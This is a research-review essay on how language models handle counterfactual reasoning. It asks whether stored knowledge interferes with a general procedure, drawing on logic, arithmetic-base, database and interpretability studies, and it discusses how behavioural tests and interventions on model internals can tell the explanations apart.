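Ignoring all stored knowledge wouldn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

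### Do beliefs affect logic problems?

Wu and colleagues tested whether stored knowledge affected how models did on 1,204 logic problems that they had not rewritten. They asked each model whether the premises and the conclusion were true, false or uncertain. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to see whether these ratings predicted which problems the model would solve.

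The models did better when they had rated more of the premises true, and when their rating of the conclusion matched the correct answer. They did worse when they had rated more of the premises false or uncertain. Most of these trends were statistically significant. If a model had followed only the logic, its ratings would not have predicted how well it did.

Interference doesn't easily explain the result for uncertain premises. The premise "John can make meals which are popular at the party" doesn't conflict with anything a model has learned. Problems with such premises may have been harder for other reasons, since the analysis adjusted for the number of premises but not for other kinds of difficulty.

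People's beliefs affect their logic too. For example, someone might argue that all dogs are animals and some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same argument with "fish" in place of "brown" would conclude that some dogs are fish. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

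In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and several models, including GPT-3.5, newly written problems of this type. People and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. People and most of the models erred mainly by accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow. On a much easier task, such as choosing what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, beliefs had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people or models. Beliefs may therefore matter most when the logic is difficult.

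### How large is the effect in newer models?

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, 2025) built a test called CounterLogic from nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. They put true and false statements about these categories into nine forms of argument, so that the same form could have a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. They gave this test and five existing ones to 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and told the models to reason only from the premises.

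When the conclusion did follow from the premises, the models were right 72% of the time on average if the conclusion agreed with their knowledge and 58% if it conflicted. A model that judged arguments only by whether the conclusion agreed with its knowledge would have scored 100% and 0%, so beliefs influenced the answers but didn't determine them. The gap was small for the simplest arguments (if A then B; A; so B) but about 32 points for arguments of the form "A or B; not A; so B". Adding steps to an argument hardly changed the gap.

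Joishy and colleagues then asked each model whether the conclusion was factually believable before giving it the problem. This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7. Since the extra question taught no logic, the models must already have been able to solve some of the problems they had been getting wrong. The researchers conclude that the models had failed to suppress their stored knowledge. The question may instead have made the instructions clearer by showing that truth and validity were separate. The question made no difference when the researchers put it in the same prompt as the problem.

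Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested models on football databases. One version contained real facts, and the other changed details such as a country's capital or a club's stadium. The correct answer always followed the database. The 214 pairs of questions had three levels: looking up one fact, linking several tables, and more complex questions, for example about the order of transfers. The table shows accuracy with the real facts and then with the altered ones:

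| | One look-up | Linked tables | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 84.8 | 77.0 → 58.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 → 100.0 | 94.9 → 88.6 | 94.6 → 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 → 96.7 | 89.9 → 69.6 | 66.2 → 55.4 |

GPT-5.4-Mini was the only one of the ten models whose gap grew at both steps, from 0 to 10.13 to 18.92 points. Wang and Liu take this growth as a sign that models fall back on familiar knowledge when reasoning becomes harder. For most of the other models, though, the gap was largest with linked tables, partly because the weaker models did so badly on complex questions that their accuracy could not fall much further.

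GPT-5.4-Mini's growing gap doesn't require a stronger pull from stored knowledge on harder questions either. With linked tables, the model kept 89% of its original accuracy when the facts changed. On complex questions it kept 75%, which is within the 71% to 80% we would expect if each question exposed it to the same risk two or three times.

The prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, so the models couldn't work through the tables in writing first. In CounterLogic, the models did write a chain of thought, and longer arguments didn't widen the gap.

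Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that had changed and report that many cited real-world facts instead of the table. This is good evidence that stored knowledge interfered in those cases, although they don't give a count and a model's explanation may differ from the cause of its answer. They leave it to future work to separate this interference from general failures of reasoning.

### Why a test needs neutral content

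If a model does worse on problems that conflict with its knowledge than on problems that agree with it, comparing the two can't show why. Researchers also need neutral problems, about invented people or made-up words, where stored knowledge favours neither answer.

Suppose three models all get 100% of yes-or-no questions right when the facts agree with the correct answer and 60% when they conflict with it. Their scores on neutral content could still differ:

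| What happens in the model | Facts agree | Neutral content | Facts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good procedure always works unless stored knowledge overrides it, which happens on 40% of conflicting questions | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| A weak procedure works on 60% of questions, and the model otherwise picks the more plausible answer | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| The procedure needs familiar content. Without it, the procedure works on 20% of questions and the model otherwise guesses | 100% | 60% | 60% |

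Interference is the whole problem only for the model in the top row. In the middle row, beliefs also affect the answers, but they replace a procedure that has already failed.

Lampinen and colleagues included arguments with nonsense words. Some versions of PaLM 2 could often tell the valid ones from the invalid ones. GPT-3.5 and an older model, Chinchilla, were strongly biased towards calling all of them valid, so they had trouble with logic even when no belief could interfere.

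The study by Yamin and colleagues had a condition that was close to neutral. They told GPT-4o and GPT-5 that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about cause and effect:

| What the statement did | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Added a new fact | Heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
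| Contradicted a known fact | Heavy rain causes deserts to expand. Does it help cacti grow? | about 50% |

Judging by the midpoint of each range, more than half of the drop appeared when the information was new but didn't contradict anything well known. This suggests that conflict was only part of the problem. Yamin and colleagues point out that the new facts weren't fully neutral, because a model has probably learned that rain has no effect on whether children eat vegetables. Some of the questions also have debatable answers, since a reader could accept that heavy rain expands deserts and still doubt that it helps cacti.

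Training GPT-4o on 160 examples with altered premises raised its accuracy to about 90% when the premise added a new fact, but barely helped when the premise contradicted a known fact.

To study the effect of never having seen altered premises in training, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. The models learned to combine two facts, but further training on altered premises taught them the shortcut of repeating whatever the premise mentioned. They never learned to ignore irrelevant premises. When the researchers mixed altered premises into the training from the start, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. At least in these small models, the difficulty came from what they were trained on and when, not from a fixed inability to combine stored facts with new ones.

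### Real documents and invented ones

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of familiar and neutral content. The researchers took 100 Wikipedia extracts, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten fictitious versions of every extract by replacing the names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version consistent, for example by ensuring that the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. The researchers also toned down descriptions that would identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter", so that a fictitious document wouldn't contradict what a model knew.

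Nine models answered questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower with the fictitious documents. Since these documents were largely neutral, conflict with known facts can't be the main reason for the drop.

The errors support this. If stored facts had overridden the text, many of the wrong answers should have matched the real-world ones, but only 1.0 to 3.2% did. The unfamiliar names might not have triggered recall of the real facts, so four models were also tested on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still between about 2 and 3%. The models therefore rarely just recited stored answers, though stored knowledge may still have disrupted an intermediate step without appearing in the final answer.

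Stored knowledge may instead have raised the scores on the real documents. A model that misreads a passage about the Apollo programme may still answer correctly from memory. This should contribute less to the gap on questions whose answers are the same in both versions, because the remembered answer is also right for the fictitious document. On those questions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the fictitious documents. If this explanation is right, much of the gap arises because stored knowledge helps with the real documents, rather than because it interferes with the fictitious ones.

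Interference probably caused some of the errors when the researchers replaced only some of the details. Accuracy fell as they replaced up to half of them, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. If unfamiliar content were the only problem, accuracy should have been lowest when they had replaced everything. A half-altered document gives real people and places the wrong dates and numbers, so it contradicts what a model learned in training more directly than a fully fictitious one does.

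The gap between real and fictitious documents was also small compared with the gaps in the 2023 counterfactual tests. Across all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% with real documents and 92.3% with fictitious ones. The researchers varied reasoning effort in one model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and more reasoning didn't remove the gap. It was 3.1 points with low effort and 4.4 with high.

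### A general method hidden by memorised answers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe finding a working procedure inside a failing network small enough to take apart. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network learned modular addition on a "clock" of 113 numbers, so 100 + 20 equaled 7.

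The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new sums suddenly jumped, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out its general method, which represents numbers as waves and combines them using trigonometry. They then returned to earlier stages of training and made two measurements:

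1. They removed everything except the waves that the general method uses, to see how well the method worked alone.
2. They removed only those waves, to see how well the network did with what it had memorised.

The general method formed gradually while the network still failed on new sums. The jump came later, as training removed the memorised answers. So for a time the network contained a general method that didn't show in its test scores.

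*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same pattern with a different mathematical operation. The general method formed between about 2,200 and 87,000 passes through the training data, while the network's error on new problems stayed flat. That error then fell suddenly during the next 33,000 passes. The general method also kept improving during those passes, so the memorised answers may not have been the only cause of the earlier errors.

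*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one explanation of grokking, in which the general and limited solutions compete. Training penalises large connection strengths, which favours whichever solution works with smaller ones. The limited solution doesn't always disappear. The fully trained networks that Zhong and colleagues studied used the mixture of general and limited methods that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

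These networks show that a model can have hidden competence, but not how common this is in large language models. They learned a single task, and the answers they memorised were correct for that task, whereas in base-9 addition the competing answers come from base-10 addition. Showing that a language model has a hidden general procedure would require a similar analysis of that model's internals.

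### Is reasoning defective if it can't set beliefs aside?

One could object that interference from prior knowledge does not excuse a model's errors. Logic concerns what follows from the premises, whether or not they are true. A judge who could apply the law only when she agreed with it would be a bad judge, however well she knew the law. Similarly, a model that can follow an argument only when the conclusion fits what it already knows lacks part of the ability to reason.

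The weakness also matters in practice. Wang and Liu point out that a table may contain private, recently updated or hypothetical values. If a model replaces them with familiar facts, its answer is wrong, regardless of its internal procedure.

People have the same weakness, as another task in the study by Lampinen and colleagues shows. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must decide which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. In earlier research, fewer than half of mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved an abstract version of the task. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models, and that relying on beliefs may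 help in the familiar situations both mostly encounter.

That explains why the weakness might arise, but it is still a weakness, even if people share it. Relying on beliefs is sensible when a surprising premise is probably a mistake, but it is harder to defend when a model is told to reason only from the premises, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues and by Joishy and colleagues.

The objection is therefore right about one ability, reasoning from premises that conflict with what the model knows. It doesn't show that the model has no general procedure or that it only recites. A model that does well on neutral content and fails only when the premises conflict with what it knows can reason without familiar facts, but it has trouble controlling their influence. Small changes may help with this. In the easy task about puddles and seas, a few worked examples took Chinchilla from a strong bias towards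 believable answers to nearly perfect accuracy.

Interference can't fully explain the errors of a model that also does poorly on neutral content. Most of the models in these studies seem to have this problem. Their scores dropped when the content was merely new, and in several cases dropped further when it contradicted what they had learned.

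## How far can better behavioural tests separate the explanations?

High scores also need interpreting, because a model can do well on a counterfactual task by turning it back into a familiar one. In Wu and colleagues' logic task, for example, a model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and recall the answer to the original problem.

This works only for some alterations. Wu and colleagues distinguish changes to how a task works, such as a new number base, from superficial changes that a simple mapping can undo, such as new words in a logic problem. The same distinction applies to their other tasks:

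| Alteration | Does a simple mapping restore the default task? |
|---|---|
| Premises about headphones instead of dogs | Yes: replace one word throughout. |
| An object drawn upside down | Yes: draw it the right way up, then flip the picture. |
| East and west swapped | Yes: read "east" as "west" and "west" as "east". |
| Addition in base 9 | No: base 9 has nine digits and base 10 has ten, so exchanging digits can't turn one into the other. |
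| Lists that start at position 1 | Not always: subtracting 1 from every position breaks some programs. |
| Knights and bishops on each other's starting squares | No: renaming the pieces would give them the wrong moves. |

In the drawing task, the researchers told the models not to use functions such as "rotate", which would have done the mapping for them. But a model might not use a shortcut even when one is available. GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in only 23% of rooms with east and west swapped, although exchanging two words would have been enough.

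Mapping back can also be part of reasoning. An argument's validity doesn't depend on whether its premises are about dogs or headphones, so a model that swaps the words and then works through the argument has solved the problem properly. The score is misleading only if the model recalls the answer after the swap. Researchers could check for this by also changing one premise so that the conclusion no longer follows. A model that recalled the old answer would then get it wrong.

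### Designs that narrow the field

A good pair of questions differs in the rule and in as little else as possible. The same sums in bases 9 and 10 also differ in how much carrying they need. If the digits are chosen at random from 0 to 8, the right-hand column needs a carry 44% of the time in base 9 and 35% of the time in base 10.

Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving out sums in which any column, including a carry, adds up to exactly nine. For example, 25 + 37 can stay. Its right-hand column adds up to twelve, so the solver carries 1 in either base but writes 2 in base 10 and 3 in base 9, giving 62 and 63. There are 2,856 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers that contain no 9s, need the same carries in both bases and have different answers. This is enough for a large test, although base 9 would still be harder for a model that converted to base 10 and back.

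Researchers should remove auxiliary demands one at a time. Letting GPT-4 run code on scrambled-alphabet problems removed two possible obstacles at once, so researchers couldn't tell from the improvement which one had mattered.

Altering a task by degrees can also help separate the explanations. In the guitar and ukulele tasks, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one, except in the popular drop-D tuning. A procedure with the standard tuning built in should fail whenever a chord uses a retuned string, even one moved by a single semitone. A gradual fall fits better with a procedure that can adjust but makes more mistakes when the adjustment is larger. However, more distant tunings may also be rarer in the training data. To separate the effects of distance and rarity, researchers need conditions that are close but rare, such as base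 9 in arithmetic, and others that are distant but common, such as base 16.

Wrong answers are more informative when researchers say in advance what each would mean. For 25 + 37 in base 9, they might list:

- 62, if the model ignored the base
- 53, if it wrote the 3 correctly but forgot to carry
- 68, if it added in base 10 and converted only the total

People can easily explain almost any wrong answer after seeing it. A list of predicted errors written beforehand can turn out to be wrong, for example if most of the errors the model makes are not on it.

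To compare models with people fairly, researchers need to give both the same instructions, examples and opportunity to write out the steps. Even then, the comparison wouldn't measure how hard other bases are in themselves, because people have also had far more practice in base 10. If people and models both did worse in other bases by the same amount, both might be relying on habits from base 10.

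### An experiment on base-9 addition

A factorial experiment varies several things at once and tests every combination. A small one on addition could have three factors with two options each, and so eight conditions:

- The base is 10 or 9.
- The numbers use ordinary digits or arbitrary letters.
- The model answers directly or writes out its working first.

If the letters q m t r z k b w p d stand for the digits 0 to 9 in that order, 25 + 37 becomes "tk + rw". The answer is "bt" in base 10 and "br" in base 9. The prompt would list the letters in order, leaving out d in base 9. Like invented names in a logic problem, the letters make it unlikely that a model has a stored answer.

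The researchers would use the matched sums and calculate the counterfactual gap for each combination of notation and working. They would also give the model the comprehension check for each base. The possible causes predict different results:

| Main cause of the gap | Effect of writing out the working | Effect of using letters | Typical wrong answer to 25 + 37 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can only carry at ten | The gap remains | The gap remains | 62 |
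| It misunderstood the base | The gap remains, and the model fails the check | The gap remains | 62 |
| Stored sums interfere with a general procedure | The gap may shrink | The gap shrinks | 62, sometimes after correct working |
| The model has too little room to work | The gap shrinks | The gap remains or grows | No single answer |
| It makes mistakes when converting between bases | The gap may shrink | The gap remains | 68, or another conversion error |

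Suppose a model that answers directly gets the following percentages right:

| | Base 10 | Base 9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98 | 60 | 38 |
| Letters | 70 | 66 | 4 |

The smaller gap alone would be weak evidence of interference, since most of the change comes from lower accuracy in base 10. Perhaps the model had relied on stored base-10 sums that it could no longer use. The increase from 60% to 66% in base 9 is better evidence. Letters make the problem harder to read, so they should lower accuracy unless the digits had been causing some other trouble. A six-point increase is unlikely to be chance with 1,000 sums in each condition, though it easily could be with 100.

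The design has weaknesses. If using letters for digits brought accuracy close to zero in both bases, the gap between them would disappear whatever its cause. A model might translate "tk + rw" back into 25 + 37, which could restore the interference. This is especially likely when the model can write out its working, so direct answers are a better test of interference. Several causes may also operate at once, and the results may fit a mixture of rows better than any single row.

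### Testing one stage at a time

Researchers can also give a model the earlier steps of a problem and test only the next one. Yang and colleagues did this with causal what-if problems. In one of their examples, a student from a low-income family has no tutor, studies five hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. What would the score have been with a tutor? They divide such problems into four stages:

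1. Identify the relevant factors: the tutor, family income, hours of study and the exam score.
2. Work out which factors affect which others.
3. Identify what the question changes, which here is whether the student has a tutor.
4. Infer the new hours of study (nine, in this example) and the new score (85).

The researchers supplied the correct results of all earlier stages, so a mistake in one stage couldn't cause a failure in the next. They used 11 existing datasets, covering text, images, code and the base arithmetic of Wu and colleagues.

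The models did well on the second and third stages. They had more trouble identifying factors, especially intermediate ones such as hours of study, and inferring the results of a change. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100, on the arithmetic problems:

| | Identify what could change | Identify the intermediate factor | Infer its new value | Infer the new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.2 | 82.1 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
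| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.9 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.3 | 79.1 | 59.1 | 52.4 |

Llama 4 Scout was better than Gemini at identifying the factors but 13 points worse at inferring the outcome. A single score for the whole problem could hide this difference, and the two models would need different improvements.

The researchers then tried two kinds of help on whole problems, using four models and four of the datasets. Specialised tools that picked out the relevant objects, names or pieces of code raised scores by 1 to 4 points. Prompts to reason in steps, or to compare several lines of reasoning, raised scores by 3 to 11 points. This suggests that inference was the larger obstacle, though better prompts can also help with other stages.

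Some of the expected answers are debatable. When a runner collapses during a marathon, the researchers accept "dehydration" as the intermediate cause but not "overexertion". The method also assumes that a model would normally solve the problem in these four stages. A model that solved it another way could fail at a stage it didn't need.

Base-9 addition is easier to divide into steps. Researchers could ask for the right-hand column of 25 + 37 alone, then supply the 3 and the carried 1 and ask for the left-hand column. If a model did well on single columns but failed on whole sums, it would be having trouble keeping track of the steps or combining them. Repeating the tests in base 10 would show whether that trouble was specific to base 9.

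### What does a model learn from a few new examples?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how models extend a small amount of new training to new cases. A few examples usually fit many rules, so every learner has to favour some rules over others, a preference called its inductive bias. If a model has learned the laws behind its training data, it should favour rules consistent with those laws.

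Vafa and colleagues took their main example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometric patterns. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with laws of motion and gravity that also applied to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet.

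A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples to get the forces right elsewhere, but this one predicted them poorly. When the researchers looked for a formula that described its predictions across many solar systems, the one they found did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed with the sample of data they used. The model could apparently predict orbits well without having learned one consistent law of gravity.

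They also tested models trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The test gives every position a random label, 0 or 1, trains a copy of the model on a few labelled sequences, and asks it to label others. The researchers repeat this with new random labels and measure two things:

- how often two sequences that lead to the same position get the same label
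- how often two sequences that lead to different positions get different labels

Both measures are needed, because a model that labelled everything 0 would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Suppose φ(*x*) is the position after the moves *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the label the model gives. The first measure is the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′), and the second is the probability that *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′).

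The Othello models tended to track which next moves were legal instead of the position itself. Different positions can allow the same next moves, so a model could pass a test of legal moves alone without distinguishing between those positions.

This method examines a model's behaviour over many small tasks, so the result depends less on any one task's peculiarities. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on this test did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the underlying state. But they trained these models on orbits or game moves, not on the wide range of text that a chatbot learns from. Further training also changes a model. A poor result might mean that the model never learned the law, or that it learned something useful that a small amount of training did not bring out.

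The new examples can also go in a prompt, so the test could be adapted to arithmetic. Researchers could show a model a dozen sums in base 7 without naming the base, including 5 + 4 = 12, which is true only in base 7. They could then check whether the model carried at seven in new sums, and repeat the test in other bases. Success in several rare bases would suggest that the model tends to infer the base from the examples and use it, as a general procedure requires.

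### What behaviour can't decide

Even very good behavioural tests may leave some explanations standing. In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store what they imagine as something like a picture or as a set of propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the knight attacks the king". The psychologist John Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the question. The argument runs as follows:

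1. A theory about how the mind stores information predicts no behaviour by itself. It also needs processes that encode what a person sees, transform it and produce a response.
2. Suppose that a set of propositions can preserve every distinction that a mental picture makes. Then there is a way to translate each picture into propositions and back.
3. For any operation on pictures, there is a matching operation on propositions: translate them into a picture, carry out the original operation, and translate the result back. If *T* is the original operation and *f* translates pictures into propositions, the matching operation is *f* *T* *f*<sup>−1</sup>, read from right to left.
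4. A theory that uses these matching operations predicts the same response to everything a person sees. If each step takes the same time as the original, it also predicts the same reaction times.
5. Behaviour therefore can't show which theory is true.

The matching operation is often simpler than this recipe suggests. Anderson's example is an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. On a picture theory, the mind turns an image of the letter in small steps until it is upright. On a propositional theory, the mind stores a description of the letter's lines and changes the number that records their angle in equally small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to decide when the letter is more tilted.

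Conversion between number bases has the same form as the operation in step 3. Suppose one model adds the base-9 numbers 25 and 37 by converting them to base 10, adding them and converting the total back, while another adds them directly in base 9, carrying at nine. If neither makes mistakes, they give the same answers, so we can't distinguish them by their scores.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support the conclusion. Hayes-Roth objected, among other things, to the assumption that a reversible translation links the internal states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can make performance qualitatively different. This limits the theorem but doesn't refute it, because Anderson requires the translation to preserve every distinction. A model that stored only the last digit of a number, for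 example, couldn't recover the rest later, and its behaviour would reveal the loss.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that two theories can predict the same responses and still differ in the steps they describe. In the later *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) compares a theory that uses an added equation to calculate response times with one in which the times follow from the number of operations. Psychologists would prefer the second, even if both fit the data. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn considered "relative complexity evidence" the main way to choose between such theories. In arithmetic, this could mean testing whether errors increase most on sums that are hard to convert between bases or on sums with many carries.

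In *Computation and Cognition*, Pylyshyn (1980) added that researchers need independent evidence about the mind's fixed machinery, because otherwise they can keep adjusting a theory to fit whatever they find. Such evidence is easier to get for language models, because their developers know how many layers they have. If a model answers directly, anyone who proposes that it performs two extra conversions for every sum has to explain how those conversions fit into its layers.

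Anderson accepted that simplicity and efficiency might show whether people use one kind of representation or two, but not what kind. Anderson also thought that direct evidence from the brain could settle the matter in principle, but that no one was likely to find it. Researchers can record and change the internal states of a language model much more easily than those of a brain, at least when the model's developers release it.

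Behavioural tests can still separate some explanations. Anderson points out that a failed prediction counts against every theory that made it, including theories that are otherwise hard to tell apart. "Always carry at ten" and "carry at the base" give different answers in base 9, so behaviour can distinguish them. A test containing only sums of two-digit numbers in base 10 can't distinguish a procedure for adding those numbers from a complete table of their sums, but longer sums would. The serious limit arises when two models behave the same way in every test we could give them. If they differ only in whether they convert to base 10, the difference may not matter to someone who needs the right answer, but it would still matter to someone who wants to know what the models reason with.

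### What does a failed capability evaluation show?

Evaluators who check whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, face the same difficulty in practice. A model's failure with a particular prompt, set of tools and limit on attempts and written working doesn't prove that it is unable to do the task. GPT-4, for example, did far better in base 9 when the prompt included worked examples, and Yang and colleagues' tools and prompts together raised scores by 5 to 14 points without changing the models. Laboratories and government institutes therefore generally advise evaluators to make a serious attempt to get the best performance they can from a model, which is called elicitation, before they report that it lacks an ability. This can involve better prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. A negative result is more convincing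 if the evaluators say what they tried and whether the scores had stopped improving, as Wu and colleagues did when they reported that the gains from extra worked examples were levelling off.

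## Can looking inside the model settle the matter?

Researchers who have a model's parameters can look for its procedure directly instead of inferring it from test scores. They can train a probe to read a fact from the model's activations, or intervene on the activations and see whether the answer changes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

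### Why a probe isn't enough

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A probe of the model's activations distinguished the two kinds of question with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96%, so the probe may have detected little more than differences in wording, and its accuracy does not show that it detects reasoning. Nabi makes no claim about what causes the model's answers.

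*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes probes as thermometers placed in a network's hidden layers. A probe can detect information in those layers, but it doesn't explain what the network does with it.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) use this difference to define competence in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. In a sentence about chickens, the choice between "cross" and "crosses" depends on whether the subject is plural, not on any extra phrase after the subject. A competent model's choice should therefore change when researchers alter its internal representation of grammatical number, and stay the same when they alter its representation of something irrelevant. Competence is how closely the model's answers match the expected ones across many such interventions. For addition, a competent model's answer to 27 + 62 should change when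 researchers alter its representation of the base.

This definition is better than one based on scores, but it depends on clean interventions. Davies and colleagues tested it only on two small older models, BERT and RoBERTa. They note that when earlier researchers erased a property from BERT's early layers, the later layers could often recover it.

### Changing Texas to California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a clear example of an intervention. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have a stored link from Dallas straight to Austin. They tested this in four steps:

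1. They ran the prompt and found the features, meaning patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, that stood for Texas.
2. They ran the prompt again with Oakland instead of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", and they found the features that stood for California.
3. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt.
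4. The model now answered "Sacramento".

A link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced "Sacramento", so the model did use the state as an intermediate step. But the researchers also found a direct shortcut working alongside it. Recall and a two-step procedure both contributed to the one-word answer, which could not be learned from a test score.

### Do models use abstract variables?

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used interventions to look for a general procedure in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. One of the researchers, Taylor Webb, had defended GPT-4 in the dispute over scrambled alphabets.

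The model had to continue patterns made of randomly chosen words. Here are two prompts of this kind, with words picked for illustration:

| Rule | Two examples | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cat sun cat, pen lid pen | oak map | oak |
| ABB | sun cat cat, lid pen pen | map oak | oak |

Llama3-70B got 95% of such prompts right. Because the words are random, knowing which words usually go together is no help.

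Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention head carry out the model's reasoning. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that carries information from one token to another.

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within each example and give the last one a role. In "pen lid pen" the last word matches the first, so its role is A.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the pattern of roles. If both examples ended in A, the next word should be an A too.
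- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, turn the role back into a word. In "oak map", the A is "oak".

The test of the first two kinds of head uses the two prompts in the table, which both have the answer "oak". Suppose researchers copy the output of some heads from the ABB prompt into a run on the ABA prompt. If that output carries the role B, the model should now complete "oak map" with "map". Since "map" is the wrong answer to both original prompts, the copied activity can't simply have contained the answer. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule but with the last two words swapped, so that the copied activity should carry the word itself.

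They measured the effect with the model's logits, the scores that it turns into probabilities. If *d* is the logit of "map" minus the logit of "oak", the effect is *d* after the copying minus *d* before it. Fairly few heads had large effects, and these heads appeared in the expected order of layers. They also connected the expected words. In ABA examples, for instance, the symbol abstraction heads mostly carried information from the first word to the third.

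The researchers then switched heads off, starting with those that had shown the largest effects. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started instead with the heads in the same layers that had shown the smallest effects, they had to switch off almost every head to produce the same drop.

Ordinary induction heads, a simpler mechanism that was already known, find an earlier copy of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They would be little use here, because no word appears in more than one example. The heads that Yang and colleagues found were mostly different (the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.13).

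This is strong evidence that a language model can apply a rule to words regardless of what they are, but the experiment was small. The researchers averaged the copying effects over 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, and used another 20 for switching heads off. The variables also weren't perfectly abstract, since the heads' output kept some trace of the particular words. The researchers suggest that such traces might explain why the content of an argument affects how well models judge its logic.

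Both rules also involve only repetition. Hodel and West, and later Stevenson and colleagues, found that models could repeat unfamiliar symbols and had trouble only with rules that depended on the symbols' order. So the three kinds of head help explain a success that behavioural tests had already found, but they don't show whether a model has an equally abstract way to find the next letter in a scrambled alphabet.

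### What makes such mechanisms form?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two rules. To check for abstract variables, they took the average difference between the network's activity for role A and role B, and used it to swap the role mid-run. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer the other rule requires.

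The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of different words | 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 words) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | all of them: near 0% | none of them: 98% |

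Networks trained on only 200 prompts failed on new prompts. But networks trained on 100 words, or on words with fixed roles, did well on new prompts like those they were trained on despite their low flip rates, so an ordinary test would not have shown that they lacked the abstract mechanism.

In one case, a counterfactual test did show what networks relied on. The researchers trained networks on 100 words with fixed roles, then swapped the roles so that words that had always been A's were now B's, and the networks failed. This supports the reasoning behind the tests of Wu and colleagues, at least for a small network on a simple task, where researchers can examine the network's internals as well as its score.

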